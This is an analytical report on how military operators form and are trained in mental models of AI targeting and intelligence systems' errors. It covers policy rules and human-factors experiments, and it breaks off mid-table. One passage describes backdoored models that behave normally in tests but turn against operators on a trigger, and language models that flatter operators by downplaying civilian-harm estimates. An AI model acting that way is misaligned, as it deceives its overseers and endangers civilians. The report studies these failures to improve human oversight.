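# Military operators' mental models of AI failures: how they form, how they are trained, and how accurate they are

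## What an operator needs to know about a learned system

A mental model is a person's working beliefs about what a system does and when it errs. Military personnel form such beliefs about the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help them recognise or rank targets or summarise intelligence, and these beliefs influence whether they accept a system's output. Researchers in human factors, psychology and computer science have studied how people form these beliefs, whether training improves them and how accurate they are. Most of the experiments tested civilians, often with simulated aids or on tasks unrelated to war, so applying the results to military use requires some inference.

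In this report, an operator is anyone who uses a system's output to make or support a military decision, including analysts and commanders. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Most of those covered here are neural networks. Many are decision-support systems, which provide recommendations or information and leave the decision to a person. This protects against the system's errors only if the person can tell, at least some of the time, which outputs are wrong.

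### Three military uses

Object recognition is the simplest use to describe. A network takes a satellite or drone image and returns labels such as "tank" or "truck", usually with a score for each, and an analyst confirms or rejects them. The US military's Maven Smart System combines this kind of computer vision with other data to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with twenty people on the system, performed about as well as a targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than two thousand support staff. Twenty people can hardly re-examine by eye everything that two thousand once handled, so they have to know which outputs to check again.

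A ranking system puts candidate targets in order. Kahn and colleagues describe how the Israeli military has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. A ranked list can hide a kind of error that an image label does not. If the system ranks an important target too low or leaves it out, the operator may never see the case and so have no chance to disagree.

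The newest use is answering intelligence questions with a large language model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it reply in prose. The policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes how this might work. Analysts ask for the priority targets in an area. The system combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts from nearby civilians, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, then asks again when new intelligence shows that the target is about to move. A single product can contain all three uses, and the memo cites reports that Maven already includes Anthropic's model Claude.

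Errors in generated prose are harder to spot than errors in image labels. An analyst can compare the label "tank" with the picture beside it, but to check a sentence in a summary of intercepts, the analyst has to go back to the intercepts, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK's rulebook for military AI, warns that believable but incorrect output from generative AI may mislead operators into poor decisions.

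### Where a network's errors come from

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units. For an image, the input is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training sets the weights. A program runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far the outputs lie from the labels, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, training looks for weights *w* that make the average

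(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*; *w*), *yᵢ*)

small, where *xᵢ* is the *i*-th of *n* training images, *yᵢ* is its correct label, *f* is the network and *L* is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label.

That average does not depend on the reasons for the network's answers, so any property of the input that helps to lower the penalty can come to influence the output. Such a property is called a feature, whether or not a person would consider it relevant. As an invented example, suppose that nearly all the training images of tanks show them on soft ground, with churned soil behind them. An analyst recognises a tank by its turret, gun and running gear, but the network may come to depend on the churned soil, which covers more pixels and separates tanks from trucks almost as well. On test images from the same source, the network agrees with the analyst and scores well. When snow covers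 the tracks, the network misses tanks that the analyst finds easy to recognise. A network may also learn a faint but reliable pattern that no analyst has noticed, and answer correctly where people make mistakes.

The snowfall is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Operators cause such shifts when they take a system to a new theatre, and adversaries cause them on purpose with decoys and camouflage.

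A program with hand-written rules might label a vehicle a tank if it is more than six metres long and its engine is hotter than some threshold. Anyone who reads the rule can work out that the program will miss a tank with a cold engine and mislabel a lorry that is long enough and has a hot engine. Large rule-based programs also fail in ways that nobody foresaw, but an engineer can usually trace the failure to particular lines and say which other cases they affect. A neural network's equivalent of the rule is spread across millions of weights or more, and reading them does not show which vehicles it will mislabel.

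Testing can reveal only some of a learned system's errors. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits, and a test set of a million images covers almost none of them. The Ministry of Defence lists the size of the input space among its reasons for using AI, because conventional software performs poorly when inputs are so numerous and complex. The same large input space that makes these systems useful therefore also makes their errors hard to list. The ministry also accepts that developers are unlikely to foresee every input outside the intended design, and that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour even within it.

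Developers and users can still find failure modes, which are describable kinds of case in which the system errs more often than usual. An operator can act on a failure mode such as "tanks in snow" because snow is visible at the moment of decision. Other failure modes give no such sign. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several that researchers have observed in experiments with the most capable general-purpose models and that could plausibly affect military systems. An adversary might tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but works against its operators when a certain trigger appears. An operator who does not know the trigger cannot spot it by studying the input, so the people who secure and test the model have to provide the protection. A language model may also give operators the answer they seem to want, for instance by playing down an estimate of civilian harm. Operators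 can partly guard against this by wording questions neutrally, which gives the model less to agree with.

### What the knowledge is worth: a worked example

An invented example shows how an operator's mental model of a system can help or hurt. A network labels vehicles in aerial images. It is right 98% of the time on clear images, which make up 80% of the total, and 58% of the time on the 20% that show snow, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. The operator, working alone, is right 80% of the time in both conditions. Team accuracy, the outcome of interest, is the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with the system's help.

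| How the operator decides | Clear images | Snow images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the system | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always follows the system | 98% | 58% | 90% |
| Follows it on clear images only | 98% | 80% | 94.4% |
| Tries to follow it on clear images only, but misjudges the condition in a quarter of cases of each kind | 93.5% | 74.5% | 89.7% |

An operator who knows only the system's overall accuracy of 90% should always follow it, since the operator's own accuracy is 80%. Knowing about snow can add 4.4 percentage points, but the operator in the last row also knows about snow and does slightly worse than someone who always follows the system, because this operator misjudges a quarter of the images. The operator relies on unaided judgement for a quarter of the clear images, which gives 0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 80% = 93.5%, and follows the system on a quarter of the snow images,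 which gives 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 58% = 74.5%. These sums assume that the misjudged images are no harder than the rest. An error rate of a quarter is plausible because thin snow, haze and pale sand can make snow hard to identify, and many real failure modes are subtler than weather.

Most of the lost accuracy comes from using the system too little. Clear images are four times as common as snow images, so needlessly overriding the system on clear images lowers accuracy far more in total than wrongly accepting its answers in snow. If operators make both mistakes at the same rate, selective use is no more accurate than always following the system once they misjudge about 23% of cases. Accuracy could not fall below 90% if an operator's only mistake were taking snow for clear weather, because at worst the operator would always follow the system. Training that makes operators more suspicious can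 therefore lower team accuracy if it does not also teach them when the system is likely to be wrong.

A system's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) identifies two properties of this boundary. Parsimony is how simple the boundary is to describe, and stochasticity is how much errors still depend on chance once it has been described. The paper adds a property of the task, dimensionality, which is roughly how many aspects of a case a person has to keep in view. The boundary in the snow example is parsimonious because one word describes it, but it is also stochastic because the network gets more than half the snow images right and a few clear ones wrong.

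This randomness limits what a prediction test can measure. Researchers often use such tests to examine mental models, asking people to predict a system's output, or whether it will err, on a given case. Even in snow the network is right more often than wrong, so a person who must answer "right" or "wrong" for each image does best by answering "right" every time. Someone who understands the snow problem perfectly then gets the same score as someone who has never heard of it. Asking how often the system will be right in each condition would be more informative and closer to the operator's actual decision, because the operator should follow the system whenever it is more likely to be correct than the operator is. To make that comparison, operators need to estimate their own accuracy as well as the network's. In snow, the network is right 58% of the time and the operator 80%.

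These accuracy figures also depend on the mixture of cases. If the unit moves north and 60% of its images show snow, always following the system gives only 74% accuracy, less than the operator achieves alone. The operator who misjudges a quarter of cases now reaches 82.1%, about eight points better than always following the system, whereas before the move the same imperfect beliefs lowered accuracy by a fraction of a point. An operator therefore learns little from a manufacturer's accuracy figure without knowing the mixture of conditions in the test.

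Reliance means acting on a system's output, and it can differ from the trust a person reports in a questionnaire. Trust calibration is how closely that trust matches the system's reliability. In the example, an operator with well-calibrated trust would have high trust in the network on clear images and low trust in snow, rather than average trust in both. Automation bias is error caused by relying on the system too much. An operator makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong label, and an error of omission by overlooking a vehicle because the system did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice when following it would have been better, as when an operator who has seen the network fail in snow starts to overrule it on clear images.

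### What official rules ask of operators

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the main US rules on autonomy in weapons. It requires the military departments to certify that operators are trained in a system's capabilities and in the doctrine and tactics for its use. The departments must also review that training periodically to ensure that operators and commanders "understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Some autonomous weapons need senior approval before fielding. For these, three senior officials verify that adequate training exists, that operators and commanders use it, and that a demonstration has shown that the training, interface and doctrine allow appropriate human judgement.

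The directive sets no measure of understanding, such as a prediction test or a pass mark. It comes closest when it instructs two officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for carrying out the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology. The two operators in the example who knew about snow could both hold a valid training certificate, even though one gains 4.4 points from that knowledge and the other does worse because of it.

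The Department of Defense also limits the directive to weapon systems, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover decision-support systems that analyse intelligence or generate target recommendations. However, the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that cue potential targets to an operator or prioritise selected targets. The training rules therefore cover an image recogniser inside a weapon but apparently not similar software used by an analyst. The memo's proposals include training operators, commanders and technical staff in specific failure modes and extending the directive to decision-support systems.

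Directive 3000.09 is under revision. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum gives the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and calls for a review every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A newer text may therefore change the training duties set in 2023.

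The operator's role may also change. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which relays a Bloomberg report, quotes a passage predicting systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. An operator who only monitors has fewer chances to judge each case independently, and so depends more on knowing beforehand which cases to stop.

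The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is broader than the US directive but less binding. Under its training provision, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states should train the personnel who use military AI, and those who approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" to make judgements that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The provision covers military AI in general, including decision support. It does not specify how much understanding is sufficient or how a state would find out whether its personnel have it.

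Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936 is the UK Ministry of Defence's principal policy framework for adopting AI safely. It covers object recognition in surveillance, AI in decision-support tools and, in its provisions on digital systems, language models. One of its five ethical principles is understanding, which requires the relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs. Project teams must identify every group of people who interact with a system and analyse those interactions to determine how much each group needs to understand. They must also define the conditions the system is designed for and tell operators what those conditions are. In the snow example, they would have to tell operators whether the design allows for snow. A nominated person in each part of the ministry must ensure that staff who work with AI are suitably qualified and experienced.

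The publication's paragraphs on understanding do not prescribe a test of it. The Ministry of Defence concedes that it can be difficult or impossible to explain a single decision of a network in human terms, and focuses instead on testing the system so that people know its overall performance and level of risk. That is a reasonable answer for deciding whether to buy or field the system. But for an operator looking at one image, overall performance is the 90% figure, which does not indicate when to override the system. The publication also requires an analysis of reasonable failure modes. Designers must report any they cannot remove to the risk owner, the person accountable for the risk, but the paragraph does not mention the operator.

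Part 2 of the publication, which holds the supporting guidance, may go into more detail. It is not available to the general public, according to the *JSP 936* entry in a set of online cards on military AI ethics produced with the UK's defence research laboratory. Another card, *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development*, lists context-specific training as part of the principle, along with transparency and explainability.

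## How people form expectations without training

Operators begin to form beliefs about a learned system before anyone trains them. They base these beliefs on the outcomes they happen to see and on what they already know about how people succeed and fail. Researchers have studied both sources, mostly with members of the public recruited online, so it is uncertain how far military experience would change the results.

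### Learning from outcomes

Bansal and colleagues tested their ideas about error boundaries in a game. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided whether each was defective. An AI adviser named Marvin recommended an answer. A worker who accepted it earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Pressing a "compute" button instead gave the correct answer but no money. Workers saw the result of each decision immediately. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so studying an object did not help, and workers could score well only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

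On average, the workers' choices moved closer to optimal as the game went on, but this learning can be uneven. The AI, Marvin, erred on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, one worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones, and lost money on those too. She then learned to override the blue ones, but made one more mistake on a red one before she treated all small circles alike. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. Her early rule was too narrow, but a worker can also form one that is too broad, such as distrusting every small object, and so reject many correct answers.

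Workers scored higher when one combination of properties, such as red and square, described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two, such as red and square or small and circular. This may be because there are more possible rules to consider when two combinations are needed. If objects have three properties with two values each, there are 12 ways to combine values of two different properties, and 66 ways to pair up those combinations. With six properties, the numbers are 60 and 1,770. Scores generally fell as the number of visible properties grew, and an aerial image has far more than six.

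Consistent errors are easier to learn because a single case can rule out a wrong guess. If Marvin errs on every small circle and nothing else, one correct answer on a small square shows that not all small objects are a problem. One case can't prove this if the errors are partly random. When Marvin erred on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, workers still improved, although the randomness made the boundary harder to learn. When it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, workers hardly improved, and only about half of them chose the better action.

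The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. On objects outside the rule, Marvin was right 85% of the time and accepting earned one cent on average, so a worker who slightly underestimated its accuracy had good reason to override it everywhere. Each version of the game had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. That left about 19 and probably makes people look like better learners than they are. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, notes that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI error.

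### Projecting human difficulty onto a machine

People who have seen few of a system's outcomes predict its behavior from what they know about people. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, asked participants to predict which of two labels a neural network had given each of a series of photographs. One photograph showed a barn, which the network had labeled a flagpole. Participants received no feedback, and a control group of 76 people also received no explanation of the network. The control group predicted 85% of the network's correct labels but only 33% of its errors. Across all 631 participants, errors were harder to predict when the categories were familiar. If the same holds for analysts, they may be least prepared for a network's mistakes on the vehicles they know best.

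Yang and colleagues conclude that people project their own judgements onto the network. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that people assume only that networks are usually right. They would then predict the true label whenever they know it. Because they know it more often in familiar categories, they would miss more of the network's errors there.

An experiment with school mathematics separates the two explanations. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international test to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and people 67%, but ChatGPT's success on a problem was unrelated to this measure of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 participants for accurate predictions of whether ChatGPT would solve a given problem, and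 222 others for accurate predictions of whether a randomly chosen person would. Participants' confidence in ChatGPT fell as human difficulty rose, about half as steeply as it did for predictions about a person. If they had merely assumed that ChatGPT was accurate, they would have made the same prediction for easy and hard problems. They still used human difficulty to judge ChatGPT, but gave it less weight than when judging a person.

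They also interpreted single results as they would a person's. Each participant saw whether ChatGPT had solved another problem and could then revise their prediction. Failure on an easy problem lowered confidence more than failure on a hard one, and success on a hard problem raised it more than success on an easy one. This reasoning is sound for students. Suppose a weak student fails 20% of easy problems and 80% of hard ones, while a strong student fails 2% and 50%. A failure on an easy problem is then ten times as likely to come from the weak student, but a failure on a hard problem is only 1.6 times as likely. ChatGPT's errors did not follow human difficulty, so its failures on easy problems revealed no more about its overall accuracy than its failures on hard ones.

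Projection also affects what people expect a model to prefer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict the choices that the language model GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf, then compared their predictions with the model's actual choices and with the participants' own. On average, the predictions were substantially closer to the human choices than to the model's. An officer who asks a language model to rank strike options could likewise wrongly expect it to weigh speed against harm to civilians as the officer would.

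People sometimes use a language model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Each person estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised the estimate. Most random pairs of questions led to no revision. When people did generalise, they relied on similarities that make sense for human knowledge but often failed to predict the model's performance. For example, Llama-2 correctly answered a puzzle about football players swapping positions, which raised people's confidence that it would answer a second, almost identically worded puzzle, but it got that one wrong. An analyst who finds one machine-written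 summary accurate could make the same mistake by expecting the next to be accurate too.

Vafa and colleagues argue that such mistakes can make a more capable model perform worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. Users may rightly use the weaker model only for arithmetic but trust the stronger one with all mathematics, and so get more wrong answers from it.

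Their evidence for this is weaker than the argument. They scored eight models on how well people's expectations, as estimated by a program trained on the survey, matched the models' performance. GPT-4 scored highest when right and wrong answers counted equally. It scored lowest, at 0.379 against 0.392 for the best small model, when the weights suited a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on a model. Nearly all of that weight falls on questions that a model gets wrong, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about those questions and ignores how many errors each model makes. People were therefore about 60% confident in answers that turned out to be wrong, whichever model gave them, and the models differed by only about one percentage point. For high-stakes use, this confidence is more worrying than GPT-4's low ranking, though all eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

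### First impressions

Early outcomes depend partly on luck. A system that is right 90% of the time has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of making at least one error in its first five outputs. If ten operators receive the same system, about four will see an early failure, and they may come to the opposite view of it from the other six.

Dreyfuss and Raux measured the effect of early failures in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question and given a useless answer. One group saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make, comparable to explaining where to install a child's car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. The other group saw equally useless but stranger answers, comparable to recommending baby food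 in reply to the same question. Belief in the chatbot's performance dropped 80% more after the strange mistakes. Of the parents who saw them, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot and 1.3% went on to use it, compared with 49% and 3.3% of those who saw reasonable mistakes. Yet raters had judged a large majority of Dewey's answers highly useful.

A network that mistakes a school bus for a tank may likewise lose an analyst's trust faster than one that confuses two similar tanks, even if both have the same error rate. But the parents saw only failures, so the experiment does not show how quickly their view would have improved after later successes. The survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests that it would have improved more slowly than it worsened. A program trained on the survey data predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their expectations after a wrong answer and a 32% chance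 after a right one.

First impressions can also last because they affect what people see next. An operator who stops using a system after an early failure doesn't see its later successes, and one who stops checking its output after a run of successes misses later errors. People also differ in how soon they settle on an approach to a task. *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023) describes a Georgia Tech experiment in which 32 people placed relief resources on a map of a storm-hit city 30 times. The best performers varied the information they relied on before settling, while the weakest settled early. The participants had no AI adviser, so this result may not carry over to beliefs about a system.

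### Judging accuracy and locating errors

*Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* (Walsh, 2023) used a similar map to test whether untrained people could judge an AI adviser. The adviser chose one of 100 locations for a generator. Its instructions were to avoid the storm's path and to prefer places with suitable conditions for power, flooding, population and access, in a stated order of importance. Walsh programmed it to break some of these constraints. The 32 participants, recruited through Prolific, read the constraints, inspected the maps, rated each placement from 1 to 7 and marked which constraints the adviser had met.

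Participants' ratings were 96% accurate when the adviser met none of the constraints and 90% accurate when it met all of them, but only about 80% accurate in between. They rated it too harshly when it met a few constraints and too generously when it met most. Walsh calls this tendency to sort performance into good and bad a binary bias. The participants were better at locating errors. The median participant correctly judged every constraint except the least important one, no-go zones, where the median score was 79%. Walsh and Feigh say that participants seldom opened the no-go map and may have decided they could ignore it. An operator who ignored a constraint protecting a hospital or a friendly position would miss every violation of it.

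Unlike operators of a neural network, the participants in this experiment knew the adviser's rules and could check each placement against the maps. The results therefore show that untrained people can audit a system when someone has told them what it should do, but not that they can work out an unknown error boundary. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, by Narayanan and Feigh, reports a later Georgia Tech experiment in which participants had two AI advisers, each of which succeeded half the time. Some participants learned in advance that the advisers could process the same information differently. Those who did not learn this were more vigilant, but they judged the advisers' relative competence less accurately when the two conflicted.

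### What each measure of a mental model misses

Researchers cannot observe beliefs directly, so how good a person's mental model looks depends on the test. In a prediction test, the score depends heavily on the mix of cases. Yang and colleagues included twice as many errors as correct labels, and their control group scored 50% overall, no better than guessing between the two labels. The group predicted the network's label 85% of the time when the network was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong. If the network had been right on 90% of the photographs, the same people with the same beliefs would have scored about 80% (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 33%). A report of a prediction test is therefore more useful if it gives separate results for correct outputs and for errors.

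A prediction test can also miss mistakes about cases it leaves out. Halfway through the assembly-line game, the worker who distrusted small red circles but not small blue ones would have passed a test with only red objects. An interview could have revealed her mistake, because she could have said which objects she distrusted. Interviews can also reveal beliefs that no researcher thought to test. But people cannot always describe what they have learned from experience, and they may give a reasoned explanation for a decision they made on a hunch. Ratings are quick to collect but lose detail. Walsh's participants could say which constraints the adviser had broken, so a researcher who saw only their ratings would have underestimated what they knew.

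Reliance is closer to what matters in use, but it depends on more than beliefs about the system. In the assembly-line game, accepting pays only if Marvin is more than 80% accurate, so a worker who thinks it is 75% accurate and one who thinks it is 10% accurate should both press "compute". If the penalty fell from 16 cents to 4, the threshold would drop to 50%, and the first worker should start to accept with no change in belief. Military operators also weigh their own skill, the time available and who will take the blame. Asking people for a probability, as Dreyfuss and Raux did, distinguishes the two workers, provided that people can express their beliefs as numbers. A unit could compare such estimates for each condition with a record of when its operators override the system.

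### Why military feedback teaches less

The workers in the assembly-line game learned the outcome of each decision immediately. An analyst who labels a vehicle in a drone image may wait days for another sensor or a patrol to confirm the label, and by then may have forgotten the image. The result may also go to a different shift or headquarters instead of the analyst. If developers have updated the system in the meantime, the result applies to a version the analyst no longer uses.

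Operators never find out whether many of the network's outputs were correct. In the snow example, an operator who learned the truth about 50 images would typically see ten with snow, four of them wrong, and forty clear ones, one of them wrong. That might be enough to make the operator suspect that the network does worse on snow. An operator who learned the truth about only five images would typically see one with snow, and the network would more likely be right about it than wrong.

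The feedback that operators do get is unlikely to be a fair sample. A unit has more reason to follow up on a vehicle the network labels a tank than on one it labels a truck. Suppose most of the network's errors in snow are tanks labeled as trucks. Following up on the supposed tanks would reveal hardly any of these errors, and the operator could conclude that the network works well in snow. Similarly, nobody investigates a target that a ranking system left off its list.

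Operators' choices about when to use an AI further narrow the sample of results they see. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants decide 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to an AI or to a person. Each problem's colour showed which of two types it was. People solved 78% of the type they found easy and 23% of the type they found hard, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants saw only the result of the option they had picked, so anyone who always chose the AI never saw people do better on the easy problems. At the end, participants chose who should handle ten problems of each type. Using the AI only for the hard problems would give 14.4 correct answers on average, using it for all of them 13.2, and never using it 10.1.

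In a mathematical model of such choices, Dreyfuss and Raux show that people who project human difficulty onto the AI never settle on the best split, however many results they see. After seeing the AI beat people on hard problems, they infer that it is more able and must also beat them on easy ones. The participants did better than this theory predicts, especially when the AI seemed less human. When the researchers made it human-like, with a name and answers that it appeared to type, 34% of participants gave it every problem at the end and 55% chose the best split. When they presented it as an impersonal black box, 15% gave it every problem and 73% chose the best split. All participants received prompt, truthful feedback on clearly marked types of problem. An operator who questions a language model through a chat window sees something much like the human-like version, and usually has to work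 out the types of problem alone.

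## Finding the failures worth teaching, and keeping the list current

Instructors can teach operators about a failure mode only after someone has found it. To find one, testers need cases with known correct answers, a type of case on which the system errs unusually often, and a description that lets an operator recognise that type. The main methods differ in whether people write the description before or after looking at the errors.

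### Testing by condition

In the older approach, testers first list conditions that might matter, such as snow, haze and darkness. They then record which conditions apply to each test image and calculate the system's accuracy under each one. Any failure mode they find this way already has a name. In the snow example, this would show 98% accuracy on clear images and 58% on snow, but only if someone had thought to record snow. Otherwise, it would show only the overall accuracy of 90%.

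d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, argue that it is extremely difficult to anticipate every kind of input on which a system might fail, since the cause could be a pose, a background or the lighting. Combinations of conditions make this harder. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 images has less than one image per combination on average. Small groups also give unreliable results. A measured accuracy of 58% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points if it comes from 200 snow images, and about 11 points if it comes from 20.

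### Grouping errors automatically

Automated methods for finding failure modes start with a model's errors. A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers before labeling it, and similar images tend to get similar lists. These lists can serve as coordinates in a space with many dimensions, where similar images lie close together and a failure mode should appear as a region with many errors.

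Spotlight, the method that d'Eon and colleagues propose, searches for such a region in the network's last layer before the output. It gives image *i*, at position *xᵢ*, the weight

*kᵢ* = max(1 − *τ*‖*xᵢ* − *μ*‖², 0)

where *μ* is the centre of the region and a larger *τ* makes the region smaller. An image at the centre has a weight of 1 and a distant image has a weight of 0. The program then adjusts *μ* and *τ* to make the weighted average error

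Σ *kᵢℓᵢ* / Σ *kᵢ*, with Σ *kᵢ* ≥ *S*

as large as possible, where *ℓᵢ* is the penalty for the network's output on image *i* and *S* is a minimum size. Without the minimum, the program could shrink the region to the single worst image. For images, d'Eon and colleagues set *S* to 2% of the test set. Once the program has found one region, it discounts the errors there and searches for another.

They tried this on a network that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The first five regions contained mostly profile views, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, black people in poor light, and Asian people. In a network that classifies product reviews, one region held Spanish reviews, which the network consistently classed as negative because it was trained only on English. Almost all of the worst individual errors on the same dataset were reviews whose star rating contradicted the text.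 A tester who reads only the worst errors may therefore learn more about mistakes in the test data than about the network. Spotlight's results on chest X-rays and on a question-answering task were more ambiguous.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, automate the description as well. Their program, Domino, works in three steps:

1. It places the images with the help of a second network that learned from pictures and text together, so that a picture of a snowy field lies close to the words "snowy field".
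2. It sorts the images into groups whose members lie close together and tend to share both a correct label and an output, such as tanks that the network called trucks.
3. It subtracts the average position of the whole class, here all tanks, from the average position of the group, and picks the phrase from a prepared list that best matches the difference.

The subtraction removes what all tanks have in common and leaves whatever sets this group apart. Domino needs the images, their correct labels and the system's outputs, but not its internal workings, so a military can use it even when the supplier keeps the network secret. Spotlight needs the numbers from the network's last layer.

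Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a model that did worse on a known group. The data were everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some of the groups reproduced a known problem in medicine, where networks that detect collapsed lungs may rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment. Such a network tends to miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, much as the network in the earlier invented example missed tanks without churned soil behind them. Domino found 36% of the known groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For everyday photographs, its top-ranked phrase named the right group in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on the type of failure.

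Domino therefore missed almost two thirds of the groups, even though the researchers had made sure there was something to find. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security. Domino is also limited by its list of phrases. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven, the system's algorithms had trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Domino might group such tanks together, but it could not name them unless someone had added a phrase like "tank without a turret" to the list.

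### Checking a description

People can describe the groups instead, but they often get the description wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer science students to explain why a network missed objects such as aeroplanes, giraffes and skis in everyday photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images and, for each group, described the kind of image on which the network did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method, PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of errors. The researchers then collected separate images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than on the object in general.

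By this standard, 73% of the descriptions of Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Three students described each group from the two methods, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups.

Descriptions that fitted most of the images in a group were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of groups from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suspect the reason is that the methods search for errors, so they can pick out the few failures in a category that the network usually handles well. For example, a network that finds 98% of tanks beside trees would still miss 20 in a test set containing 1,000 of them, and someone who saw only those 20 would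 conclude that trees were the problem.

A false warning can lower team accuracy by as much as a true one raises it. In the snow example, suppose instructors also tell operators to distrust the network at dusk, although it is as accurate then as on other clear images. Operators who obey replace the network's 98% accuracy at dusk with their own 80%. If a tenth of all images are clear ones taken at dusk, team accuracy falls by 1.8 points. If a quarter are, it falls by 4.5 points, slightly more than the 4.4 points that the true warning about snow adds.

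A unit can avoid this by checking each description on fresh images before teaching it, but it needs enough images that match the description. Johnson and colleagues left out 44 of their 180 descriptions because they could not find 15 matching images for each, even in a large public collection of everyday scenes. Someone who suspects that a network misses a particular missile launcher under netting will probably have far fewer images to test with.

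### Choosing which failures to teach

Operators can remember only so many warnings, and some failure modes matter more than others. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for choosing among them:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

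Coverage measures how much of the problem a warning addresses, and the error ratio measures how often the warning is justified. In the snow example, the network gets 84 of the 200 snowy images wrong and 116 right, and it gets 16 of the 800 clear images wrong. Snow therefore accounts for 84 of the 100 errors, a coverage of 0.84, and has an error ratio of 84/116, or about 0.72. The table compares the snow warning with a broader and a narrower one, whose counts are also invented.

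| Warning | Images | Errors | Coverage | Error ratio |
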